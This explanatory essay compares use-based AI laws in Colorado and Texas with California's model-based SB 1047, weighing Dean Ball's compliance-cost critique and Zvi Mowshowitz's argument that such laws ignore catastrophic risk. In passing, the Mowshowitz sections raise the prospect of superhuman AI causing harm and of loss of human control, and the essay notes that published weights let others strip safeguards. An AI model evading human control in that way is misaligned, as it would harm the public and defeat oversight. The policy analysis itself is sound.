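# Critiques of use-based AI regulation: the cost to ordinary users and the gap on catastrophic risk

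## Regulating AI by use or by model: the Colorado and Texas laws

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, and Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, argue that American state laws that regulate AI according to how people use it heavily burden ordinary businesses for ordinary uses. Mowshowitz adds that these laws do nothing about catastrophic risk, meaning mass casualties, very large damage or loss of human control that AI causes or enables.

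Use-based regulation applies to an AI system according to what it is used for. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants is covered whether the software is a large language model or a simple statistical program, but using the same software to schedule meetings is not covered. Colorado's AI act of 2024 took this approach. Model-based regulation instead depends on a property of the model, such as its training cost, the computing power used to train it, or its capabilities. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied to a company that trained a very expensive model even if nobody had used the model yet. Such rules target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

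Whether a law regulates AI by use or by model largely determines who has to comply with it. Use-based laws put most of their duties on deployers, the businesses and other bodies that use AI systems in their own work, and some on developers, who build or substantially modify those systems. Model-based laws apply only to the few developers that can afford to build the largest models.

### Colorado's act of 2024

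The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205*, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, applied mainly to "high-risk" AI systems. A system was high-risk if it made a consequential decision about a Colorado resident, or was a substantial factor in making one, regardless of how powerful the system was. A decision was consequential if it materially affected whether somebody got a service or opportunity, or its cost or terms, in one of eight fields: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

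The statute defined "substantial factor" more broadly than the term suggests. An AI output qualified if it assisted in making the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whether or not it did. The definition also covered any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that was used as a basis for the decision. If a recruiter pasted two CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and relied on its comparison, that comparison would probably have qualified.

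The act had a long list of exclusions, including calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and chatbots with a suitable usage policy. But these exclusions did not apply if the tool was a substantial factor in a consequential decision, and a tool that was not a substantial factor was never high-risk in the first place, so the list did little more than offer reassurance. Two other exclusions had more effect, one for systems that perform a narrow procedural task and one for systems that detect patterns in past decisions without displacing human assessment.

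A company with 200 employees that bought software to rank job applicants would have been a deployer under the act. It would have owed applicants reasonable care, the negligence standard, which means taking the precautions a sensible party would take in the circumstances, to protect them from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined such discrimination as unlawful differential treatment *or impact* that results from the use of an AI system and disfavours people on grounds such as race, age, disability, religion or limited English. The word "impact" brings in disparate impact, the legal theory under which a harmful effect on a protected group can be unlawful without any intent to discriminate. The company could therefore have been liable if its software turned away older applicants, even if it had no wish to do so.

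The company would then have needed a risk management policy and a programme to carry it out, specifying the people and procedures it used to find and reduce such risks. These would have been measured against the AI risk framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, or an equivalent, with allowance for the company's size and complexity.

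The company also had to complete a written impact assessment of this one use. The assessment had to cover the software's intended uses and benefits, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the company's steps against it, the categories of input data, the outputs, any performance metrics, and the monitoring arrangements. The company had to repeat the assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification, and keep the records for at least three years after it last used the system. One assessment could cover a set of comparable systems, and an assessment written for another law counted if it was reasonably similar.

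Before making a decision, the company had to tell applicants that it was using a high-risk system and for what purpose. If it rejected them, it had to give them the main reasons, including how far the software had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. Applicants could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The company also had to describe its high-risk systems on its website. If it discovered that the software had caused algorithmic discrimination, it had to notify the attorney general within ninety days.

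The firm that made the software also had a duty of care. It had to give customers documentation on training data, known limitations, testing for discrimination and proper use, detailed enough for them to do their own assessments. A customer could itself become a developer by deliberately changing the software in a way that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. A business that complied gained a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise.

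Deployers with fewer than fifty full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk programme, the impact assessment and the website statement. To qualify, they had to use the system as its developer intended, not train it on their own data, and make any comparable impact assessment from the developer available to consumers. The duty of care, the notices and the appeals still applied to them. A twenty-person letting agency using a tenant-screening tool, for example, would have had less paperwork but would still have had to explain its refusals. The act also treated insurers as already compliant if they were subject to existing state rules on algorithms, and banks if they were under equivalent supervision.

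Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so individuals could not sue under it. A violation was a deceptive trade practice under the Colorado Consumer Protection Act, which allows civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. A business could defend itself by proving that it had found and corrected the violation through its own testing, internal review or user feedback, and that it otherwise followed a recognised risk framework.

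Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024) reported that Polis signed the bill "with reservations" and asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before the start date, then February 2026. His letter to the legislature, as summarised in JD Supra's *Colorado’s First of its Kind Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, described the bill's focus on high-risk systems and the duty it placed on developers and deployers. His legal objection was that discrimination law generally targets intentional conduct, whereas this bill regulated results whatever the intent. Texas legislators took much the same position a year later.

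### Three versions of one Texas bill

In October 2024 Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican member of the Texas House, circulated a draft of the Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, or TRAIGA. A revised version followed in December as HB 1709. Both closely resembled Colorado's act, and Ball read them that way. In March 2025 Capriglione filed a third version, HB 149, which kept the name but little of the earlier design. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

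| | October 2024 draft | HB 1709 (December 2024) | HB 149 (enacted June 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI that makes, or is a "contributing factor" in, a consequential decision; some banned uses | The same plan, with "substantial factor" as the test; some banned uses | A short list of banned purposes, whatever the field; extra limits on government bodies |
| Legal standard | Effect: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Effect: reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Intent |
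| Paperwork | Risk policies, impact assessments, notices to consumers | Risk policies, impact assessments, notices to consumers | No impact assessments; notices mainly from government bodies and health-care providers |
| Regulator | Attorney general, with a new AI council | Attorney general, with a new AI council | Attorney general; the council cannot make binding rules |
| Penalties | Fines for uncured violations, heavier for banned uses | Fines for uncured violations, heavier for banned uses | $10,000–12,000 per curable violation left uncured after 60 days; $80,000–200,000 per incurable one |

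HB 149 forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, incite self-harm or crime, infringe constitutional rights, or produce child sexual abuse material. A disparate impact alone is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. An employer whose ranking software unintentionally rejects older applicants at a higher rate could therefore have been liable under Colorado's act, but would not be liable under HB 149 on that fact alone. Federal employment law still applies in both states.

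Ball and Mowshowitz criticized two earlier versions of TRAIGA, the October draft and HB 1709. The enacted law dropped most of what they criticized, including the duty of care, the risk policies and the impact assessments. Their criticism applies to a kind of bill that several states considered, but it does not describe the law now in force in Texas.

### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024, regulated AI by model instead of by use. It covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million. A business that adapted such a model became responsible for the result only if the adaptation took a large amount of computing power and cost more than $10 million. A landlord or hospital that only used a covered model had no duties under the bill.

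SB 1047 also addressed much larger harms than Colorado's act, which dealt with decisions about one person at a time. The bill covered "critical harm": mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage; harm on the same scale from a model acting with little human oversight; and comparably grave threats to public safety.

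The bill would have required developers, before training a covered model, to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and misuse, and build in a way to shut it down fully. Before releasing the model, they would have had to test whether it could cause or enable critical harm, and they could not have released it if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. The bill would also have let the attorney general sue and protected employees who raised concerns from retaliation. The legislature passed it in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, partly because it singled out models by size and cost instead of by the setting in which people used them.

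### Delay, lawsuit and repeal in Colorado

The duties in Colorado's act never took effect. In a special session in August 2025, the legislature moved their start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, according to a later update to Werner (2024), *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*. In April 2026 xAI, the AI company that Elon Musk founded, sued to block the act, and the US Justice Department sided with xAI.

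Accounts differ on what stopped enforcement, though both of those cited here may be right. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reported that a federal court issued a temporary restraining order on 27 April. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler instead credited Attorney General Phil Weiser, who confirmed after the suit that he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending.

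Senators introduced SB 26-189, the replacement for the 2024 act, on 1 May 2026, and it cleared both chambers by 12 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The House vote was 57 to 6 and the final Senate vote 34 to 1. Polis signed it on 14 May. The 2024 act had passed the House by a narrower margin, 41 to 22, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Senator Robert Rodriguez sponsored both bills.

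The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) still regulates by use. It keeps the concept of a consequential decision and seven of the eight fields, dropping legal services. It now covers "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output that helps somebody make a decision about an individual, whether or not the technology counts as AI. The duties apply only when the output "materially influences" a consequential decision, which means it must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. Under the old act, it was enough that the output could alter the outcome. The new act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, translate, draft or organise information for human review. It exempts general chatbots too, provided that nobody markets or sets them up for consequential decisions and their usage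 policy forbids that use.

What it drops is most of the internal paperwork. The law firm Davis Polk lists risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and the duty of reasonable care among the omissions. The duty to report algorithmic discrimination to the attorney general has gone as well. For the company that ranks job applicants, what remains is roughly this:

- a clear notice before it uses the software, which can be a prominent public posting
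- within thirty days of a rejection, a plain-language account of the decision and the software's part in it, with a way to ask for more
- a chance for the applicant to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a trained person with power to overrule the decision look at it again
- records showing compliance, for three years

Developers must still supply documentation and must now also tell deployers about material updates. The small-deployer exemption is gone. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, pointed out that the new act applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the old exemption covered only the risk programme, the assessments and the website statement, which no deployer now has to produce.

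Existing state anti-discrimination law still applies, and when someone sues under it, the new act divides fault between developer and deployer. The act also voids contract terms that would shift either party's liability for its own discriminatory conduct to the other. Only the attorney general can still enforce the act's own duties. Until 2030, he must give a business sixty days to cure a violation if he thinks a cure is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature gave his department $46,190 to implement the act in the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time position.

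The new duties start on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's pending lawsuit could delay them. The suit originally challenged the law that has since been repealed, but it was still pending on 8 October, when Mills wrote about it in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

Much of the detail depends on the attorney general's rules, which the act requires by the same date, 1 January. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists a first draft on 11 August 2026 and a comment period running until a hearing on 26 October. A revised draft came out on 6 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology, banking and other business groups objected at the hearing to the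 short time for compliance and to possible conflicts with existing laws.

The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made the most specific complaint. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on its behalf to the revised draft's presumption that a software output about a person materially influenced a decision if the decision-maker reviewed the output and then reached a decision consistent with it. The presumption would apply even to a recruiter who reads the file, forms a view and happens to agree with the software. The business can rebut it with evidence of independent review, as Crenshaw acknowledged, but would have to keep that evidence for every decision that matched the software's output. This could bring back some of the paperwork that the legislature removed.

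Crenshaw also asked for a twelve-month delay and complained that the department had published no quantitative estimate of compliance costs. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adjust, but that promise does not bind later enforcement. Crenshaw expected the final rules only shortly before the start date.

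## Dean Ball's argument that the laws burden ordinary business users

Dean Ball, a technology-policy writer and self-described techno-optimist, thinks the United States should pass some AI legislation soon, but he opposes use-based laws. The day after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* that such laws lead to "regulatory neuroticism", in which government keeps documenting and assessing uses of AI whether or not this is worth doing. He pointed to California, where an executive order already required prospective state contractors to document all their uses of generative AI. He also expected the category of "high stakes" uses to grow, because American policymakers stretch such terms and, by his account, count casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure".

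Over the following months Ball turned this into an argument against particular bills, beginning with a Hyperdimensional essay on the October 2024 draft of TRAIGA. He first objected that the draft defined an AI system so loosely that, on some readings, the term covered basic operations in Microsoft Excel. The draft exempted spreadsheets and databases unless somebody used them for a consequential decision.

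A business needs a separate impact assessment for each covered use. It has to redo every assessment on a fixed schedule, and again whenever the developer substantially changes the model. Ball thought frontier language models change that much almost every month. If a business can also break the law through its software's discriminatory effects, even unintended ones, it has to consider whether each use could ever have such an effect. Ball expected many businesses to comply whenever one was even plausible.

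Ball's example was an electrician who uses a language model to write bids, answer customers or diagnose faults. The example is weak because both the draft and HB 1709 exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. Ball put that threshold very roughly at $7.5 million in annual revenue, and few electricians who write their own bids run a firm of that size. The burden would have fallen mainly on mid-sized and large companies that use AI for routine office work.

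### Seven uses of AI in one hire

In a January 2025 Hyperdimensional essay on HB 1709, Ball gave the example of a company that uses seven AI systems from seven developers to hire one person. The systems write the job description, place the advert on social media, screen out bots, filter the applications, schedule interviews and contact candidates, extract information from CVs, and work out a salary. Ball concluded that each use would probably need its own impact assessment, even if a person made the final choice.

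Ball put the possible fines at $350,000 to $1.4 million. The lower figure is seven violations at the bill's minimum of $50,000. Seven violations at the ordinary maximum of $100,000 come to $700,000, half his upper figure, and he did not explain the gap. He may have counted two violations for each use, such as a missing assessment and a breach of the risk policy. A simpler explanation is that he used the higher maximum for banned uses and for violations that a business cannot cure. Capriglione's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* set a separate range of $80,000 to $200,000 for these, and seven times $200,000 is $1.4 million.

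A missing impact assessment would hardly belong in that higher range, because the company could still write it. The attorney general had to give 30 days' written notice before suing, and could not sue if the company fixed the problem in that time and documented the fix. Ball imagined a company that had skipped its assessments because it did not know about the law. That company would have had to produce them within the 30 days to avoid a fine. A company that continued the violation faced a further fine of $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

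More importantly, the seven uses may not all have needed an assessment. Under HB 1709, an AI output was a "substantial factor" only if the decision-maker considered it, it was likely to alter the outcome, and it weighed more heavily than any other factor. Ball applauded this definition, which the October draft had lacked. But for the seven uses, he mostly asked whether the AI could affect somebody's access to a job, which is a much easier test to meet.

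| Use | Would the AI output outweigh every other factor? |
|---|---|
| Writing the job description | No. Nobody weighs the wording of the advert when choosing between applicants |
| Advertising on social media | Arguable. The platform's algorithm largely settles who sees the advert, but showing an advert may not count as a decision about employment, and the platform runs the algorithm |
| Screening out bots | Only if the system blocks people and no human checks |
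| Filtering applications | Yes, for everyone the system removes before a person looks |
| Scheduling and outreach | No, if a person has already chosen whom to interview |
| Extracting information from CVs | Usually not, unless the tool also scores the applicants |
| Setting the salary | Yes, if the employer adopts the figure |

On this reading, filtering and salary-setting clearly qualify, adverts and bot screening might, and most of the rest do not. Ordinary fines would be $100,000 to $200,000 for two uncured violations and $200,000 to $400,000 for four.

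The bill also had an oddity that Ball did not raise. A consequential decision had to affect a "consumer", which the bill defined to exclude anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context". A job applicant arguably acts in that context, in which case none of the seven uses would count. A court would probably have rejected this reading, because the bill lists employment among the covered fields, but no company's lawyer could have been certain of that.

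The hiring example fits Colorado's 2024 act better than the Texas bill. In Colorado it was enough that the output helped with the decision and could have changed it, so a ranking that a recruiter consulted along with several other things would have counted, though it probably would not have in Texas. Ball (2025), in *The EU AI Act is Coming to America*, acknowledged that legislators had a reason to prefer the looser test. New York City's 2021 hiring law used a narrow test, and advocates complained that employers could avoid the law by having somebody glance at the software's recommendation.

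### Rewrites, liability and doubt

Ball's claim that companies would constantly have to rewrite their assessments was stronger against the October draft, which required a new assessment twice a year and did not define a substantial modification. HB 1709 made the assessment annual and limited "substantial modification" to a deliberate change that reasonably increases the risk of algorithmic discrimination, so an ordinary monthly update to a language model would not have triggered a rewrite. When a change did trigger one, the company had ninety days, long enough to cover several updates in one document.

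Someone would still have had to judge each update, though the company using a model usually cannot see what the developer changed. A single assessment could cover a "comparable set" of systems, but that would have helped a company with three CV-ranking tools more than a company whose tools did seven different jobs.

Ball's argument about liability was more accurate, though he overstated it. HB 1709 dropped the word "impact" from its definition of algorithmic discrimination and referred only to discrimination that state or federal law already forbids. Ball welcomed this change but argued that disparate-impact claims would return through the duty of reasonable care, because courts have long accepted them. He was probably right. But he also wrote as if any negative effect on a protected group were enough for liability. American employment law is less strict, since an employer can defend a practice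 with a disparate impact by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. HB 1709 also gave companies that had carried out their duties a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care.

That presumption matters for Ball's prediction that companies would comply well beyond what the law required. A company that was only missing paperwork risked little by waiting, because it would have 30 days to fix the problem. A discrimination claim is different, because a company cannot easily cure a rejection that happened a year ago, and an assessment already on file would have been its best protection. A cautious company would therefore have assessed its bot screening and perhaps its adverts. It seems less likely that many would have assessed an interview scheduler. Companies also had a reason not to write assessments, because the attorney general could demand them, and Ball warned that the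 government would use their contents against the companies.

Colorado's task force on the 2024 act reported in January 2025, after months of meetings, that the people it consulted were in "firm disagreement on approach" over what "substantial factor" should mean. In Texas, the lawyer Oliver Roberts objected in Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025) that the key definitions in HB 1709 were circular and vague. They were not circular, because a decision was consequential if it affected somebody's access to jobs, housing and so on, whether or not AI played any part. His complaint about vagueness is fairer, because the bill gave no method for working out which factor weighed most when a recruiter reads a score, a CV and a reference before deciding.

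The charge of regulatory neuroticism is also somewhat overstated. The bills left most of the documenting to companies, and Ball himself describes companies under the October draft as writing reports to themselves and putting them in a drawer. The bills also did not cover uses unconnected with the listed fields, though a large company would still have had to review all its uses of AI to find out which ones were connected.

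### The European cost estimate

Ball based his estimate of the overall burden on the EU's AI Act, arguing that the state bills had copied so much from it that estimates of its costs would roughly apply to them too. He cited the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, as estimating that the Act would add up to 17 per cent to any corporate spending on AI, with 5 to 15 per cent as the more normal range.

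The 17 per cent comes from a study that CEPS led for the European Commission. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used a reference AI system that cost €170,000 to develop. They listed the tasks a company would have to do to meet five proposed requirements, estimated the minutes each would take, and priced the time at €32 an hour. This came to about 343 hours, or €10,977 a year. Extra data, security testing and a fifth of a full-time employee brought the total to €29,277, or 17.22 per cent of the development cost.

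That is the cost to a company that does none of this work already. Most companies test their software for accuracy anyway, and they get faster with practice. Allowing for both, Renda and colleagues lowered the estimate for 2025 to €18,629, or 11 per cent. They assumed the size of the discount and scaled it by how heavily each industry relies on data.

Both percentages apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed make up a tenth of all AI systems. Across all AI spending, 17 per cent becomes 1.7 per cent and 11 per cent becomes 1.1 per cent. Ball missed this, as others had before him. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* publicised a total for the whole economy that seems to have come from applying the 17 per cent to all AI investment, and CEPS published a rebuttal.

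CEPS's rebuttal, *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), also suggests where Ball's "5 to 15 per cent" came from. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk, and Ball seems to have mistaken that share for a cost.

Even the corrected figures do not apply directly to Colorado or Texas. More than a third of the €29,277 is for robustness and accuracy, which is mostly developers' work, and the five requirements do not include a deployer's impact assessment. Renda and colleagues expected that a small company buying a certified standard system would pay nothing directly, though the developer would pass on part of its costs in the price. The state bills required the buyer to write an impact assessment, but not to get the outside certification that the European study priced separately at €16,800 to €23,000 per system.

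Some of the study's choices make the cost look too low. It left out fees for lawyers and consultants, although companies told the researchers that they would need legal advice for every part of compliance, at €250 to €1,600 an hour. It also used a labor rate of €32 an hour, which most experts at one of its workshops thought too low for people who work on AI. Doubling that rate would add about €11,000 a year per system.

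Measuring the burden as a percentage of AI spending understates it for the businesses Ball has in mind. A company that filters CVs with a general-purpose chatbot may spend very little on the chatbot, but its assessment takes as long to write as one for an expensive system. As a rough guide, the European study estimated that documents and record-keeping cost €4,390 per system per year. At that rate, Ball's seven uses would cost about €31,000 a year, and the two that clearly met the Texas test about €9,000. Either sum could exceed what the company pays for the software. Neither would be a large expense for a company with $50 million in revenue, unless hiring were one of a dozen departments with similar costs.

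Ball reasonably cautioned that the study predates ChatGPT and assumed that most AI systems have a single narrow purpose. When one model does hundreds of jobs, a tenth may be far too low an estimate of the share of uses that a law would cover.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Nobody has been able to measure the cost of complying with the laws Ball criticised, because no business has had to comply with them. BillTrack50 lists a committee referral in March 2025 as the last action on HB 1709, and Colorado replaced its 2024 act before the act's duties began. The best available evidence concerns preparation for the Colorado act and the cost of an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

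Colorado's state government would itself be a deployer. The Colorado General Assembly's (2024) fiscal note on the 2024 act predicted that agencies would spend more on compliance as they developed or deployed AI. The legislature's analysts assumed that the act would not apply to any existing state computer system, because most of these followed rules that people had programmed. Then software companies built generative AI into products that many offices already used. According to the Colorado General Assembly's fiscal note on the 2026 replacement, the state's Office of Information Technology has since been cataloguing these products and evaluating their risk.

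This is good evidence for Ball's point about everyday software. Such a law can cover an employer that has bought nothing new, because a supplier has updated a product the employer already uses. But making a catalogue takes much less work than writing an assessment for everything in it, and a feature that drafts emails would rarely have counted as high-risk.

Other state figures are less informative. McLeer (2026), in *JBC Staff Fiscal Analysis*, put the appropriation for the replacement act at less than half the first estimate, but this small sum covers the state's own expenses, and a law that costs the state very little to run could still cost a business a lot. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a think tank that favours free enterprise, concluded from the definitions of developer and deployer that most employers with a connection to Colorado would be subject to the 2024 act. However, the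 definition of a deployer included only those that used a high-risk system, and it does not show how many employers did.

The GDPR is the closest comparison for actual spending. It also requires companies to write impact assessments, and Ball sees it as the ancestor of these bills. Renda and colleagues collected several surveys of what it had cost. In one from 2019, about half of small businesses had spent between €1,000 and €50,000, and another 18 per cent had spent more. In a 2020 report from DataGrail, a company that sells privacy software, 74 per cent of small and mid-sized businesses had spent more than $100,000. These results differ too much to support a precise forecast. The figures also cover everything a company does with personal data, so assessing a handful of AI uses should cost less.

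Colorado's new act has no better cost figures so far, so the US Chamber of Commerce complained in October 2026 that an estimate was missing. Crenshaw asked the state to publish one and base the timetable on it. The Chamber claims to represent more than three million businesses, many of which would bear these costs. It has an obvious stake in the matter, but the request is reasonable, and an estimate would help readers check the Chamber's claims as well as the state's.

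Crenshaw also identified costs unrelated to impact assessments. Under the revised draft, a business would have to name the sources of the personal data it used, including data brokers, schools and former employers, and would be presumed to know where its software vendor got the data. If third parties held the relevant data, the business would have fifteen days to give the person a list of all of them. Crenshaw called the naming rule unworkable for companies with many vendors and proposed that they disclose only categories of sources. An employer that buys ranking software may well not know where the vendor's data come from, and would first have to add a contract term requiring the vendor to disclose it.

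## Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that rules on uses leave catastrophic risk untouched

Mowshowitz, who publishes weekly roundups of AI news, fears that advanced AI could kill everyone. He also wants people to benefit from today's AI, and he largely agrees with Ball about how use-based laws would burden them. He further objects that these laws would not protect against the outcomes he fears most.

Mowshowitz set out the argument in his post on Newsom's veto of SB 1047. He starts from the fact that frontier models are general. People can quickly put a capable enough model to any use, so a rule about uses doesn't change what the model can do. Once the public has access, people will use the model for whatever it can do, and nobody has much control over that. If the developer publishes the weights, the trained parameters needed to run the model, nobody has any control, because hackers, terrorists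 and rival governments can run their own copies and ignore the rules. Nobody can then recall the model or undo the damage. Mowshowitz concludes that only the developer can hope to prevent a catastrophe without "massive intrusions into everything".

Mowshowitz has little faith in punishing misuse afterwards. He estimated that around 10 per cent of software engineers would welcome a loss of human control over the future. Even if the figure were far lower, one determined person with a dangerous enough model might be enough to cause a catastrophe. But he thinks the main danger comes from AI systems smarter than humans, rather than from how people use the models. Such systems could do harm whether or not anybody intended it, and the threat of a fine for misuse would not stop them.

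Mowshowitz was writing about California, but his point also applies to Colorado's 2024 act. If a criminal group used a chatbot to break into a water company's control system, the act would not treat the chatbot as a high-risk system, because that use involves no decision about a Colorado resident's job, loan or housing. The chatbot's developer would therefore have no duty under the act to prevent the attack. The act's 2026 replacement has the same gap because it also applies only to consequential decisions about individuals.

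This gap comes partly from what Colorado's legislators chose to cover. A use-based law could also cover the control of power grids, and requiring grid operators to test AI before connecting it might prevent a serious accident. Mowshowitz's claim is therefore right about Colorado but too sweeping about use-based regulation in general. However, even the broader law would not stop the criminal group, which would ignore it.

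It would also be unfair to fault an anti-discrimination law merely for failing to prevent catastrophes. The gap becomes an objection when someone proposes regulating uses instead of regulating frontier developers, which is how Mowshowitz understood Newsom's veto.

### Whether rules on uses could add to the danger

Mowshowitz also makes a stronger claim, that regulating uses is "plausibly making us actively less safe". In the veto post, he offers little support for this beyond saying that the approach lets developers build dangerous models without supervision and even encourages them to. He found a more specific reason a few weeks later in the October 2024 draft of TRAIGA.

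Mowshowitz, in *AI #88*, judged that draft worse than passing no bill. He had not read it in full, but he had questioned Anthropic's chatbot Claude about it and checked the wording of key provisions himself. He was struck by an exemption for developers who released a system under a free and open-source licence and published its weights. The exemption applied if the system was not deployed for high-risk purposes and the developer had taken reasonable steps to ensure that nobody could use it for such purposes "without substantial modifications".

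Mowshowitz interpreted "substantial modification" to include almost any deliberate change that created a new foreseeable risk of discrimination. Users could make such a change for free, perhaps just by giving the model a custom instruction. A company that gave away a highly capable model would then probably not be liable for what followed, while a business that used the model would face assessments and lawsuits. He concluded that the draft encouraged companies "to ensure their AIs are not under control".

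The exemption would have worked this way only on his broad reading. If a custom instruction does not count as a substantial modification, anybody can take a general-purpose open-weight model as its developer released it and use it to rank job applicants. The developer would then struggle to show that it had taken reasonable steps to prevent this use, and might well lose the exemption.

The exemption also gave companies little incentive to publish their models' weights. It lifted duties that mostly concerned discrimination, and a company that publishes the weights of a frontier model gives up much of what it could earn by selling access. Few companies would do that to avoid writing impact assessments.

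Mowshowitz also allowed that the draft could reduce catastrophic risk in one way, by destroying the economic incentive to build AI at all. If the law were as costly as he expected, that effect could outweigh the encouragement to release weights. He did not compare the two effects, so his second claim is possible, but he did not show that it is likely.

Mowshowitz was more convincing on the draft's choice of targets. It exempted tools that only answer questions in natural language, provided they had a suitable usage policy. He thought this exemption would not cover GPT-4 or Claude, which also write code. If it was meant to, he wrote, the drafters were exempting "the actually dangerous cases". He made the same complaint about the EU's AI Act, which classes an AI teacher as high-risk. He thought the high-risk step was creating the frontier model that the teacher runs on. The act also has some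 requirements for large models, starting at 10²⁵ training operations, but he doubted they would add much safety.

The open-source exemption matters much less under HB 149, the version that Texas enacted, because that version dropped the duties the exemption would have lifted. But HB 149 barely addresses catastrophic misuse either. The nearest provision bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to incite crime. This would probably cover somebody who built a chatbot to urge people to bomb a power station. It would not cover the developer of a general-purpose model that somebody used to help with the bombing, because the developer had no such intent, and helping with a crime is different from inciting it. The law's list of banned purposes does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, and the law does not require developers to test their models for these risks.

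### The case for regulating systems instead of models

In his veto message, which Mowshowitz reproduced in full, Newsom accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 covered expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also said it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

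Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom had vetoed the bill for being too narrow. Newsom had recently warned of the bill's "chilling effect", and a broader one would surely have had less chance of his signature. Ball believed at least some of the veto message.

Newsom had a point about small models, whatever his motive. Developers can give a small model much of a large one's ability by training it on the large model's outputs, a process called distillation, so a threshold based on cost will miss some dangerous models. Rules on uses would do no better if the person using the small model ignored them. Use-based laws can also create a false sense of security, since a state can pass a long AI act that does nothing about catastrophes.

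Mowshowitz replied to the point about basic functions that SB 1047 restricted no functions. The bill dealt with whether a model was safe to release, and after release "you're in the clear". That is correct for a business that only uses the model, but the developer would still have had to undergo yearly audits and report safety incidents.

Mowshowitz may also have read too much into Newsom's plans when he expected the governor to regulate only uses. In the announcement that Strange Loop Canon quotes, Newsom asked experts for an analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks". He had also signed SB 896, which requires the state to analyze the threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. Neither step required anything of developers, but both concerned dangers well beyond hiring and lending.

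Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, defended Newsom's general approach in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined legislators in 1984 who fear that computer chips will detonate bombs or run hidden cameras, and so require Intel to certify that each new chip poses no unreasonable risk. Intel could not sensibly certify this, because the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera. Lee thought AI models were similar. Companies build them into products, and a regulator needs to know whether a product can act in the physical world, who its customers are and whether a person oversees its decisions. He conceded that rules for finished products could be stricter than SB 1047, as Ball feared.

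The analogy fits a model that supplies one component of a harmful plan, but it fits less well when the model supplies the skill, since a chip contributes no knowledge of how to build the bomb. Lee also accepted one of Mowshowitz's main premises, that once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot prevent others from removing the safeguards. He opposed SB 1047 partly because it might have stopped companies from publishing weights.

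Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, made the most general version of the case in March 2024. *AI safety is not a model property* argues that a model usually lacks the information it would need to tell good uses from bad ones. A phishing email, for example, is an ordinary email with a link to a malicious page, and the model that writes the email never sees the page. The model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. They made a similar point about biological weapons. Much of the information is already on the internet, and the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells and spreading the result. Most questions an attacker would ask are ordinary questions about synthetic biology.

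They therefore wanted most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners and blocklists of malicious addresses. They considered the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which SB 1047 also used, rather arbitrary. But their claim was mainly about misuse by people and applied less strongly to accidents, and they made an exception for content that is harmful in itself, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

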